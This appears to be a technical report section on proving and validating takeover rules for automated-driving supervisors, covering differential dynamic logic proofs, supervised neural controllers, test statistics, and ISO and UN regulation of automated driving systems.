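Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, include the supervisor's checking interval in the proof. All three worked at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and Selvaraj also worked at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. Their supervisor receives an acceleration request from any driving function and either passes it on or brakes hard. It has to stop the car before a critical position, such as a stationary obstacle. The formula to prove has the form:

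initial conditions → [(surroundings; supervisor; motion)*] guarantee

The star means that the three steps repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The motion step can last any time up to T, the longest interval between two checks. The result therefore covers trips of any length and checks at irregular intervals.

The supervisor passes on the request if the distance to the critical position is at least:

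vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

Here v is the car's speed, a is the largest acceleration the driving function can request and b is the supervisor's braking rate. This is the rule from the obstacle example. At 15 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 6 and T = 0.3 seconds, it gives the same 24.9 metres.

The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before and after every repetition. In this case, the invariant is that the distance is at least v² / 2b, which describes the recoverable set of the braking fallback. The engineer has to find the invariant, and KeYmaera X then helps to prove three claims:

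1. The initial conditions imply the invariant.
2. If the invariant holds, it still holds after one repetition, whatever acceleration the driving function requests within its limits.
3. The invariant implies the guarantee.

The proof uses symbols instead of numbers, so it applies to every combination of speed, braking rate and checking interval that meets the stated limits.

The formula assumes that the driving function might accelerate as hard as it can until the next check. Selvaraj and colleagues also tried a less cautious rule, which uses the acceleration the driving function has actually requested. In the example, a driving function that holds its speed then keeps control until the distance falls to 23.3 metres, and one that is already braking at 3 metres per second squared keeps it until 20.9 metres. The researchers proved that, for all permitted values, this rule never intervenes earlier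 than the cautious one. Simulation could have checked this only for the values that someone chose to test.

Their first version of this rule was wrong. Suppose T is 1 second and the car moves at 1 metre per second while braking gently at 2 metres per second squared. The formula requires only 8 centimetres, but the car needs 25 centimetres to stop. The formula treats the car as if it would roll backwards after stopping and recover some of the distance. With an obstacle 10 centimetres away, the check would pass and the car would hit the obstacle. The researchers corrected the formula by adding a separate case for cars that stop before the next check. They point out that the wrong formula could have been proved in a model that examined only the end of each full interval.

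Each assumption in the proof becomes a requirement on another part of the vehicle. The driving function must keep its requests within the stated limits, and the motion controls must carry out the supervisor's commands accurately. The perception software must report the critical position while the car can still stop. At 100 km/h, the top speed in the paper's example, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 64 metres to stop, so the sensors must see at least that far. The model also assumes that the car never rolls backwards, so the proof does not cover a steep, slippery road where it could.

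The model has no brake delays or disturbances, which the researchers leave to future work. A developer could include a known brake delay in T, as the 0.3 seconds above do. The proof also takes the critical position as given. The paper's example calculation *adds* the desired separation to the obstacle's position. Unless the separation is negative, this puts the critical position beyond the obstacle, and a supervisor proven correct for that position would stop the car too late.

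### How a faulty supervisor can pass

A theorem prover can accept a faulty supervisor if the model leaves out the situations in which the supervisor fails. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) presents two such models and "proves" the same faulty supervisor safe in both. The supervisor checks that the car will not reach the obstacle before the next check, but not that the car will still have room to brake at that point.

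**An obstacle that moves out of the way.** The first model assumes that an obstacle is never too close for the car to stop. This seems reasonable when an obstacle first appears, since no supervisor could prevent that crash, but the model applies the assumption again at every check, even to an obstacle that was there all along.

Suppose the car is stationary 1 metre from an obstacle, and the supervisor checks once per second. The driving function requests an acceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared. The limit is 2, which would move the car exactly 1 metre before the next check, so the supervisor approves the request. One second later, the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. At the assumed braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, it needs 0.54 metres to stop, but it has only 0.1 metres left.

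In reality, the car hits the obstacle 1 metre from the starting point, because the supervisor has made a safe outcome impossible. The model excludes this crash because its assumption now requires the obstacle to be at least 1.44 metres away from that point.

To test for this error, a developer must show that the loop invariant never requires the surroundings to change in the car's favor. The obstacle must be able to stay where it is from every state that satisfies the invariant. The faulty proof used the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle", which fails the test because it includes states where the car is too close to stop. A stronger invariant, "the car can still stop before the obstacle", passes. But the faulty supervisor does not maintain it, so the safety proof correctly fails.

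The second model also assumes that the driving function never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance before the next check. Together with the assumption about obstacles, this assumption rules out every collision, whatever the supervisor does.

A developer can detect this by deleting the supervisor from the model. If the proof still holds, it shows nothing about the supervisor. The common check that the model allows at least one run would miss the problem, because this model allows many runs, all of them harmless.

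The corrected supervisor also allows for the braking distance after the next check. In the example, it would require 1.67 metres and reject the request. The researchers applied their tests to all three models:

| Model | Invariant | Safety proof alone | Safety proof with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle moves out of the way | Not yet past the obstacle | Succeeds | Fails |
| Obstacle moves out of the way | Can still stop | Fails | Fails |
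| Supervisor has nothing to do | Not yet past the obstacle | Succeeds | Fails |
| Corrected | Not yet past the obstacle | Succeeds | Fails |
| Corrected | Can still stop | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The fourth row shows that a test can fail because the invariant is too weak, even when the supervisor is correct. The developer then has to find a stronger invariant.

Monitoring the assumptions on the road would not replace these tests. Selvaraj and colleagues note that in the first model, a monitor would detect the broken assumption only after the supervisor had approved the unsafe acceleration. The tests cover only these two errors, not others such as a wrong braking rate or a missing type of road user.

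### Supervising a neural network on a motorway

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) apply differential dynamic logic to a trained network that chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. They prove that a supervised car on a straight lane never collides with the one other car in the model, for a trip of any length. The proof allows the reaction time and the available braking force to vary within limits during the trip.

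They then use a tool called ModelPlex to derive the supervisor's runtime check from the proved model, which avoids the kind of manual translation between vehicle code and model that Krook and colleagues relied on. They tried two ways of using the check. One replaces an unsafe action with the fallback's action, and the other, a shield, chooses the safe action that the network rates highest.

In each of 1,000 simulated runs, the network's car started with enough room to stop, and the car in front then braked hard. The network's car crashed in 996 runs when the network drove alone and in none with either version of the supervisor. Hard braking was rare in the network's training because the simulator's other cars seldom do it.

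The group then trained a second network with many more emergency stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 runs. They next analysed this network mathematically and simulated the unsafe cases they found. These simulations produced 8,713 crashes in which the car in front braked hard, none of which had occurred in the 1,000 runs.

The analysis took 1.9 hours for a network with only two layers of 16 neurons, and the effort grows exponentially with the network's size. KeYmaera X checked the main proof for the supervised car in about 15 seconds, and this difference supports the basic argument for a supervisor.

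The simulator caused two further problems. Its default "brake" command lowers a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15. The proof would not apply to that command, so the researchers had to use a different setting and train a new network. The simulator also produced a few crashes that the proof rules out, in which the car braked immediately and still hit the one in front. These disappeared when the researchers used smaller time steps. A developer whose test contradicts a proof therefore has to examine both.

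The proof treats a car ahead and a car behind as separate cases. The fallback brakes if the other car is ahead and accelerates if it is behind. In ordinary traffic, with cars both ahead and behind, the two responses would conflict. The researchers also ran a version of the supervisor written in Python, rather than the verified code their tools can generate.

### Proving more of the recoverable set during operation

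In the proofs so far, an engineer derives a formula in advance. Jäger and colleagues sort the ways of deriving switching logic into three groups: such formulas, fixed sets of safe states, and *proofs on demand*, which a computer produces during operation.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, use proofs on demand to reduce unneeded takeovers. Their method starts with a recoverable set that a computer has proved before the drive. At each control step, the supervisor calculates where the driving function's command would lead. If the result lies outside the proved set, the supervisor does not switch immediately:

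1. It calculates what the fallback would do from the new state. If the fallback stays safe for unlimited time, the supervisor adds the new states to the set and accepts the command.
2. If that fails, it can search for a *patch*, a short sequence of actions that leads back into the proved set. If a patch passes the same safety check, it becomes part of the fallback.
3. If both attempts fail, the fallback takes control.

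The proof still holds after each addition, because the set still contains no unsafe state and the fallback always keeps the system inside it. The method can also prove requirements with deadlines, such as "after entering the strip at the edge of the track, the car leaves it within 2 time units".

The researchers simulated a racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. Most proofs were needed in the first lap, and later laps needed about 40 each. In 15,000 control steps without an initial set, proofs that tried to add the smallest regions succeeded 2,945 times, and the supervisor took over 123 times. When the regions were four times as wide, the proofs failed more often, so there were 803 additions and 268 takeovers.

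On a desktop computer, the ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds and a proof on demand took less than a second. A car moving at 15 metres per second could travel nearly 15 metres before the proof finished. The researchers suggest letting the fallback drive in the meantime and using the new proof on later occasions. Finding patches took 4 hours for ten laps of the Spielberg track and 18 hours for Silverstone, so they recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment.

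*Neural certificates*, learned functions meant to show that a controller is safe, can also be checked during operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies them over a limited period ahead, without preparation before the drive. This could make learned barrier functions more trustworthy, but a proof for a limited period is a weaker basis for a takeover rule than a proof for unlimited time.

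Maderbacher and colleagues' proofs cover unlimited time, but the car in their model is a single point that can change speed instantly. Its fallback steers to the middle of the track and stops there with no braking distance. The racing results show that, during operation, a computer can enlarge the set of states proved safe. Applying the same method to a road car would require a model with realistic braking, which would make each proof harder to compute.

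## Showing that the rule holds across the operational design domain

A proof about a takeover rule applies to a model in which the brakes always reach the assumed deceleration and the supervisor always measures the gap correctly. For approval, a developer must show that the rule also holds for real vehicles, on every road and in all the weather that the operational design domain (ODD) allows. This means listing the proof's assumptions and showing, for each one, that it is true throughout the ODD, that the vehicle will detect in time when it is false, or that it fails rarely enough to accept.

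### Tracing each assumption

The motorway ODD described earlier covers dry roads, speeds of at most 90 km/h, visibility of at least 150 metres and a grip of at least 0.65. Under the RSS rule for following another car, if both cars travel at 90 km/h (25 m/s), the supervisor takes over when the gap falls below 30 metres. This figure assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of at most 2 m/s² during that time, and braking of 6 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the lead car.

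An ODD limit suits conditions that depend on the place or the weather. A run-time check suits conditions that can change during a trip, provided that the vehicle can measure them early enough. Tests before approval suit properties that the design fixes, such as a computer's delay. Most assumptions need more than one of these methods. The last column of the table shows how much room the car would lack at 25 metres per second if each assumption were wrong.

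| Assumption | ODD limit | Run-time check | Test before approval | Room lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fallback brakes at 6 m/s² or more | Dry road, grip of at least 0.65 | Grip estimate, brake pressure | Full-load stops with worn tyres on each road surface | 11 m if it brakes at 5 m/s² |
| The brakes take effect within 0.5 s | None | Timer on the supervisor's computer | Longest delay with the computer fully loaded | 7 m if they take 0.7 s |
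| The driving function accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² | None | Limiter on motor commands | Maximum commands on a test track | 3.5 m if it reaches 3.5 m/s² |
| The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | None | None that acts in time | Recordings of emergency stops | 8 m if it brakes at 10 m/s² |
| The measured gap is correct | Visibility of at least 150 m | Comparison of two sensors | Drives with a more accurate reference sensor | 1.5 m if the reading is 1.5 m too long |
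| The supervisor detects a stationary car 69 m ahead | Visibility of at least 150 m | Monitor of sensor range | Detection of dark, low and partly hidden vehicles | 19 m if it detects the car at 50 m |

Working through the first row reveals a mistake in the ODD, which sets no limit on gradient. A grip of 0.65 allows braking at 6.4 metres per second squared on a level road. On a 5% descent, gravity reduces that to 5.9, which is less than the proof assumes. The developer could exclude descents steeper than 3%, which would rule out some motorways in hilly country, or base the rule on braking at 5.5 metres per second squared, which covers descents of up to almost 9% but adds 5 metres to the gap.

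The same row excludes icy roads, which offer far less grip than the required 0.65. To also drive on wet roads, the developer would need a grip monitor, but it might report low grip only when the car is already too close to the one ahead. Suppose it reports a grip of 0.4 when the car is 30 metres behind another that is still on a dry stretch. The rule now requires 60 metres. If the car slows gently, at 1 metre per second squared, it meets the rule again after about 3.5 seconds, because a slower car needs less room. The proof does not cover that period. A developer could treat it as a small, measured risk, or keep the longer gap whenever the road might be slippery.

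The hardest assumption to secure is that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. No ODD can exclude cars with good brakes, and a check would detect hard braking only after it had begun, so the developer has to estimate how often the assumption fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lead car makes an emergency stop once in 2,000 hours of following, and that one such stop in 500 exceeds the limit. The assumption then fails once in a million hours of following. Many of those failures would be harmless, because the gap is usually longer than the minimum, but the developer must include them in the risk budget.

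ISO/TS 5083, the industry's technical specification for automated driving, treats this work as a separate task. The November 2024 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), has one clause on assumptions external to the driving system and another on confirming them.

### Covering the scenarios

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail:

- A **functional scenario** is a description in words, such as "the car ahead brakes sharply on a motorway".
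- A **logical scenario** lists the quantities involved and their ranges, such as a gap of 15 to 100 metres and braking of 2 to 8 metres per second squared.
- A **concrete scenario** gives each quantity one value, such as a gap of 31 metres and braking of 7.5. A simulator or test track can run only concrete scenarios.

The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly with the number of quantities that vary. A scenario in which the lead car brakes could have eight: the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, the lead car's braking rate, the moment it starts to brake, the road's grip, its gradient and the sensor error. Ten values for each give 100 million concrete scenarios. If each lasts 10 seconds, 1,000 computers running ten times faster than real time would take 28 hours to simulate them all. Adding a car in the next lane, with its own speed, position and braking rate, multiplies the work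 by 1,000, so the same computers would take more than three years.

A proof removes much of this work because it covers every combination of values within its limits. Engineers can then use simulation mainly to test what the proof leaves out, such as the supervisor's actual software, its perception errors and encounters that no formula describes.

The developer can also choose concrete scenarios so that every possible pair of values from two different quantities appears at least once. For eight quantities with ten values each, 121 scenarios are enough. Such a set would probably reveal a supervisor that fails on steep descents with low grip, but it could easily miss a failure that occurs only when the gap is also short.

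**Searching for counterexamples** works better for such combinations. The developer defines a margin, such as the smallest gap during a run, and a program repeatedly changes the scenario to reduce it. If the margin reaches zero, the program has found a crash. Suppose the developer has overlooked the effect of gradient on the 30-metre rule. In the worst case on a 5% descent, the car has about 1 metre less room than it needs. If this crash requires four quantities to lie in the worst tenth of their ranges, random sampling finds it about once in 10,000 runs. A search can find it much sooner, because each steeper descent or shorter gap measurably reduces the margin.

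A search that finds no crash does not prove that none exists. It also cannot show how often a crash would happen, because it is designed to select unusual scenarios.

**Statistical sampling** estimates that rate. The developer samples scenarios as often as they occur in traffic, or simulates rare ones more often and corrects the estimate for this. Suppose a lead car brakes hard once in 1,000 hours, and 10 of 5,000 simulated cases of hard braking end in a crash. Hard braking then occurs 1,000 times per million hours and leads to a crash in 0.2% of cases, so the estimated rate is 2 crashes per million hours. With only 10 simulated crashes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 4 per million hours. The estimate also depends on the simulator and the assumed frequency of hard braking, so the developer needs traffic recordings to support both.

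### What failure-free hours show

Suppose a vehicle has driven n hours without a dangerous failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−λn). It falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A higher rate would therefore produce a clean record less than one time in 20, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

λ ≤ 3/n per hour

To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in 10 million hours, a developer needs about 30 million test hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of test hours, so the test would have to last about 47 million hours.

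According to Krook, testing a vehicle's decision software requires 255 million miles without an accident. By the same formula, that distance supports an upper bound of about 1.2 accidents per 100 million miles, close to the US rate of road deaths. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day at an average of 40 km/h, would take 2.8 years to drive that far. Strictly, the count restarts after a software update that could affect safety. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, but using many versions of its software.

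The hours must also represent the whole ODD. If fog makes up 1% of driving, a million failure-free hours include only 10,000 in fog. The bound for fog is then one failure in about 3,300 hours, even though the overall bound is one in 330,000. A developer who tests mainly in sunny places could have even less evidence about fog.

Data on near misses can reduce the amount of driving needed. Krook mentions estimating the failure rate from the distribution of a *threat metric*, a measure of how close the vehicle comes to an accident. Suppose the time to collision falls below 2 seconds once in 100 hours and below 1 second once in 10,000 hours. If the pattern continues, it reaches zero once in a million hours. This method works poorly for missed detections. A car could drive normally, with no near misses, until it fails to detect a stationary lorry and hits it.

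The choice of metric matters too. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested several metrics on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that a metric ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Such a metric is useful for monitoring a fleet, but a supervisor that relied on it alone would confuse crashes with normal driving far too often.

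### Testing both channels together

Multiplying the driving function's failure rate by the supervisor's seems to greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose 30,000 hours of driving show that the driving function makes fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, and 3,000 tests without a miss show that the supervisor misses fewer than one error in 1,000. The product is fewer than one uncorrected error in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million hours of driving to show directly.

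The multiplication is valid only if the supervisor is no more likely to fail when the driving function does. The following invented example has almost the same average rates, but both channels are worse in low sun:

| Condition | Share of driving | Dangerous errors | Errors the supervisor misses | Uncorrected errors per million hours of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 1 in 200 hours | 5% | 2.5 |
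| All other conditions | 99% | 1 in 20,000 hours | 0.05% | 0.025 |
| Average or total | 100% | 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.1% | 2.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.1 uncorrected errors per million hours, but the true rate is 25 times higher.

The developer therefore has to test the supervisor on errors that the driving function actually makes, in the conditions where it makes them. To show directly that the supervisor misses fewer than one in 1,000, the developer would need 3,000 such errors. At one error per 10,000 hours, collecting them would take 30 million hours, so the apparent saving in test time disappears. Inserting faults is much quicker, but a tester who makes the driving function ignore a car in clear weather would not discover the problem with low sun.

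A practical compromise is to record both channels during supervised test drives, find the conditions in which both perform badly, and insert faults under those conditions. The developer can also narrow the ODD. In the example, excluding low sun removes only 1% of the driving but cuts the rate of uncorrected errors by a factor of 100. The supervisor could enforce that limit without a camera, because it can calculate from the time and the car's position and heading whether the car is driving towards a low sun.

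An update to the driving function can change which errors it makes. The developer must therefore measure again how often the function and the supervisor fail together, even if the supervisor is unchanged and its proof is still valid.

### Formal evidence in a safety case

ISO's draft definition of a safety case requires the argument to be comprehensible as well as valid, so a file of machine-checked proofs would not be enough by itself.

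Krook divides the vehicle into sensors, sensor fusion, decision and control, and actuators, and looks for evidence suited to each. Control theory offers established methods for the actuators. Engineers can measure the accuracy of sensors and sensor fusion by replaying recordings and comparing the output with what was really there. Replay is less useful for decisions, because braking or changing lanes alters what other drivers do next. A formal model can include those reactions.

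The thesis contains a paper on safety cases that Krook wrote with Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian at Chalmers. Their approach uses a proof as evidence that engineers have divided a vehicle-level safety requirement correctly among its components. For the following rule, such a safety case could contain these claims:

1. Within the ODD, the vehicle hits the car ahead less often than the risk budget allows.
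2. If all the assumptions hold, the vehicle never hits the car ahead. The evidence is the proof.
3. The software in the vehicle matches the model in the proof. The evidence is the method that generated the code, or tests comparing the two.
4. Each assumption holds, or fails less often than a stated rate. The evidence comes from the ODD limits, run-time checks and tests in the table of assumptions.

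For the first claim, the proof shows that a collision requires at least one assumption to fail, so the collision rate cannot exceed the sum of the rates at which the assumptions fail. If each of the six assumptions fails at most once in 60 million hours, the collision rate is at most one in 10 million hours. Adding the rates, unlike multiplying them, is valid even if the failures coincide. The bound holds only if the list of assumptions is complete and the third claim is true. It usually overstates the collision rate, because most failed assumptions do not lead to a crash.

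The remaining difficulty is showing that the components meet the proof's requirements. A proof may require that a sensor never overestimates the gap by more than 1.5 metres, but testing cannot show that a larger error will never occur. Tests can only support a failure rate, and supporting a rate as low as one in 60 million hours would take 180 million hours without a failure. The developer can run some tests on a bench instead of in a car, or add a second sensor. But combining the two sensors' failure rates again raises the question of whether they fail together.

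### What the ISO standards require

ISO 26262, the standard on electrical and electronic faults, requires a safe state for each hazard and an estimate of how soon after a fault the hazard could arise. The supervisor has to detect the fault and respond within that time. The repaired rule sets the same requirement for internal safety constraints. The standard recommends, but does not require, formal verification for software with the two highest hazard ratings.

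ISO 21448 covers performance limitations. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger them, evaluate known hazardous scenarios, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough. They also set validation targets, such as a number of failure-free hours or kilometres. If the risk is too high, they can restrict the function, for example by removing a condition from the ODD. This standard matters more than ISO 26262 for a learned driving function, since most of the disengagements that Hanselaar and colleagues cited came from performance limitations.

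ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their training data and monitoring after release. It can help a developer argue that a learned detector is good enough for its role, but the takeover rule still needs a separate argument.

ISO/TS 5083 covers these topics together for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, from design to operation. The draft uses collision-rate calculation as an example of validation and has an annex on AI. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published. All four ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and they leave the takeover formula to the developer.

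### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which have the same technical content. The first falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and the second under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China.

Neither the official summaries nor the session reports mention a formal takeover rule. The drafters relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A developer can use a proved takeover rule as evidence in the safety case, but an authority would still have to judge whether that evidence is sufficient.

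According to comments by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), the draft requires a system to manage the boundaries of its ODD safely and, where necessary, to reach a minimal risk condition. The UN texts call this state a "mitigated risk condition". Japan's transport ministry, MLIT (2026), also lists a safe stop after a malfunction among the requirements.

SAE, an engineering association, proposed clarifying the guidance that accompanies the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, a vehicle that leaves the ODD would have to aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules, whichever of the regulation's two classes of automated feature it uses. A supervisor that always brakes in its lane would have difficulty meeting that aim on a motorway.

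The rules do contain some numbers. A May 2026 amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds fallback to a mitigated risk condition and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared to an annex table. If an authority treated this deceleration as a limit on the fallback's braking, the 30-metre gap in the following rule would grow to 58 metres.

Manufacturers must test in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic, and their test environments must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Consumer Reports objects that this benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria. For example, a developer cannot use the 3/n calculation to work out how many hours to test without a target rate.

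Consumer Reports also warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It wants an independent assessment of each safety case. An assessment would be particularly useful for formal evidence, because a proof can be correct even if its assumptions are false.

After approval, manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. SAE explains in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that this item does not cover a vehicle that stops in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop. Manufacturers might therefore not have to report an unneeded takeover that forces the driver behind to swerve. Consumer Reports would like American regulators to also collect data on whether the system had left its ODD, whether it started a fallback, and how many miles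 the fleet drove, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

Several questions remain open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper for the October 2026 meeting raises the questions of how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, and what the system must do and record afterwards. Another British paper identifies requirements that have no matching provision for assessing them. When too little time remains for a handover to a human, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want the vehicle to carry out its fallback instead of starting the handover. Japan has proposed a review of end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. The review could lead to specific requirements for such systems, but the proposal contains none yet.

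### When the rules take effect

UN News wrote in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly one month, while MLIT expected January 2027. The legal notice supports the later date. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft regulation. The regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force six months after that notice unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. CTV News reported 62 parties, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections.

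The forum formally established the global technical regulation on 24 June by entering it in the UN's registry, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides that it cannot.

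| Instrument | Status on 5 December 2026 | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period still running | About 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | In the UN registry since 24 June 2026 | When a country brings it into national law |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published on 30 July 2026 | New vehicle types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |

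China's standard is mandatory and covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the human in a Level 3 vehicle does not respond to a request to drive, the system must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it. A supervisor that can only brake in its lane could not meet this requirement, so the developer would need a fallback that can change lanes and a takeover rule that leaves enough time to use it.
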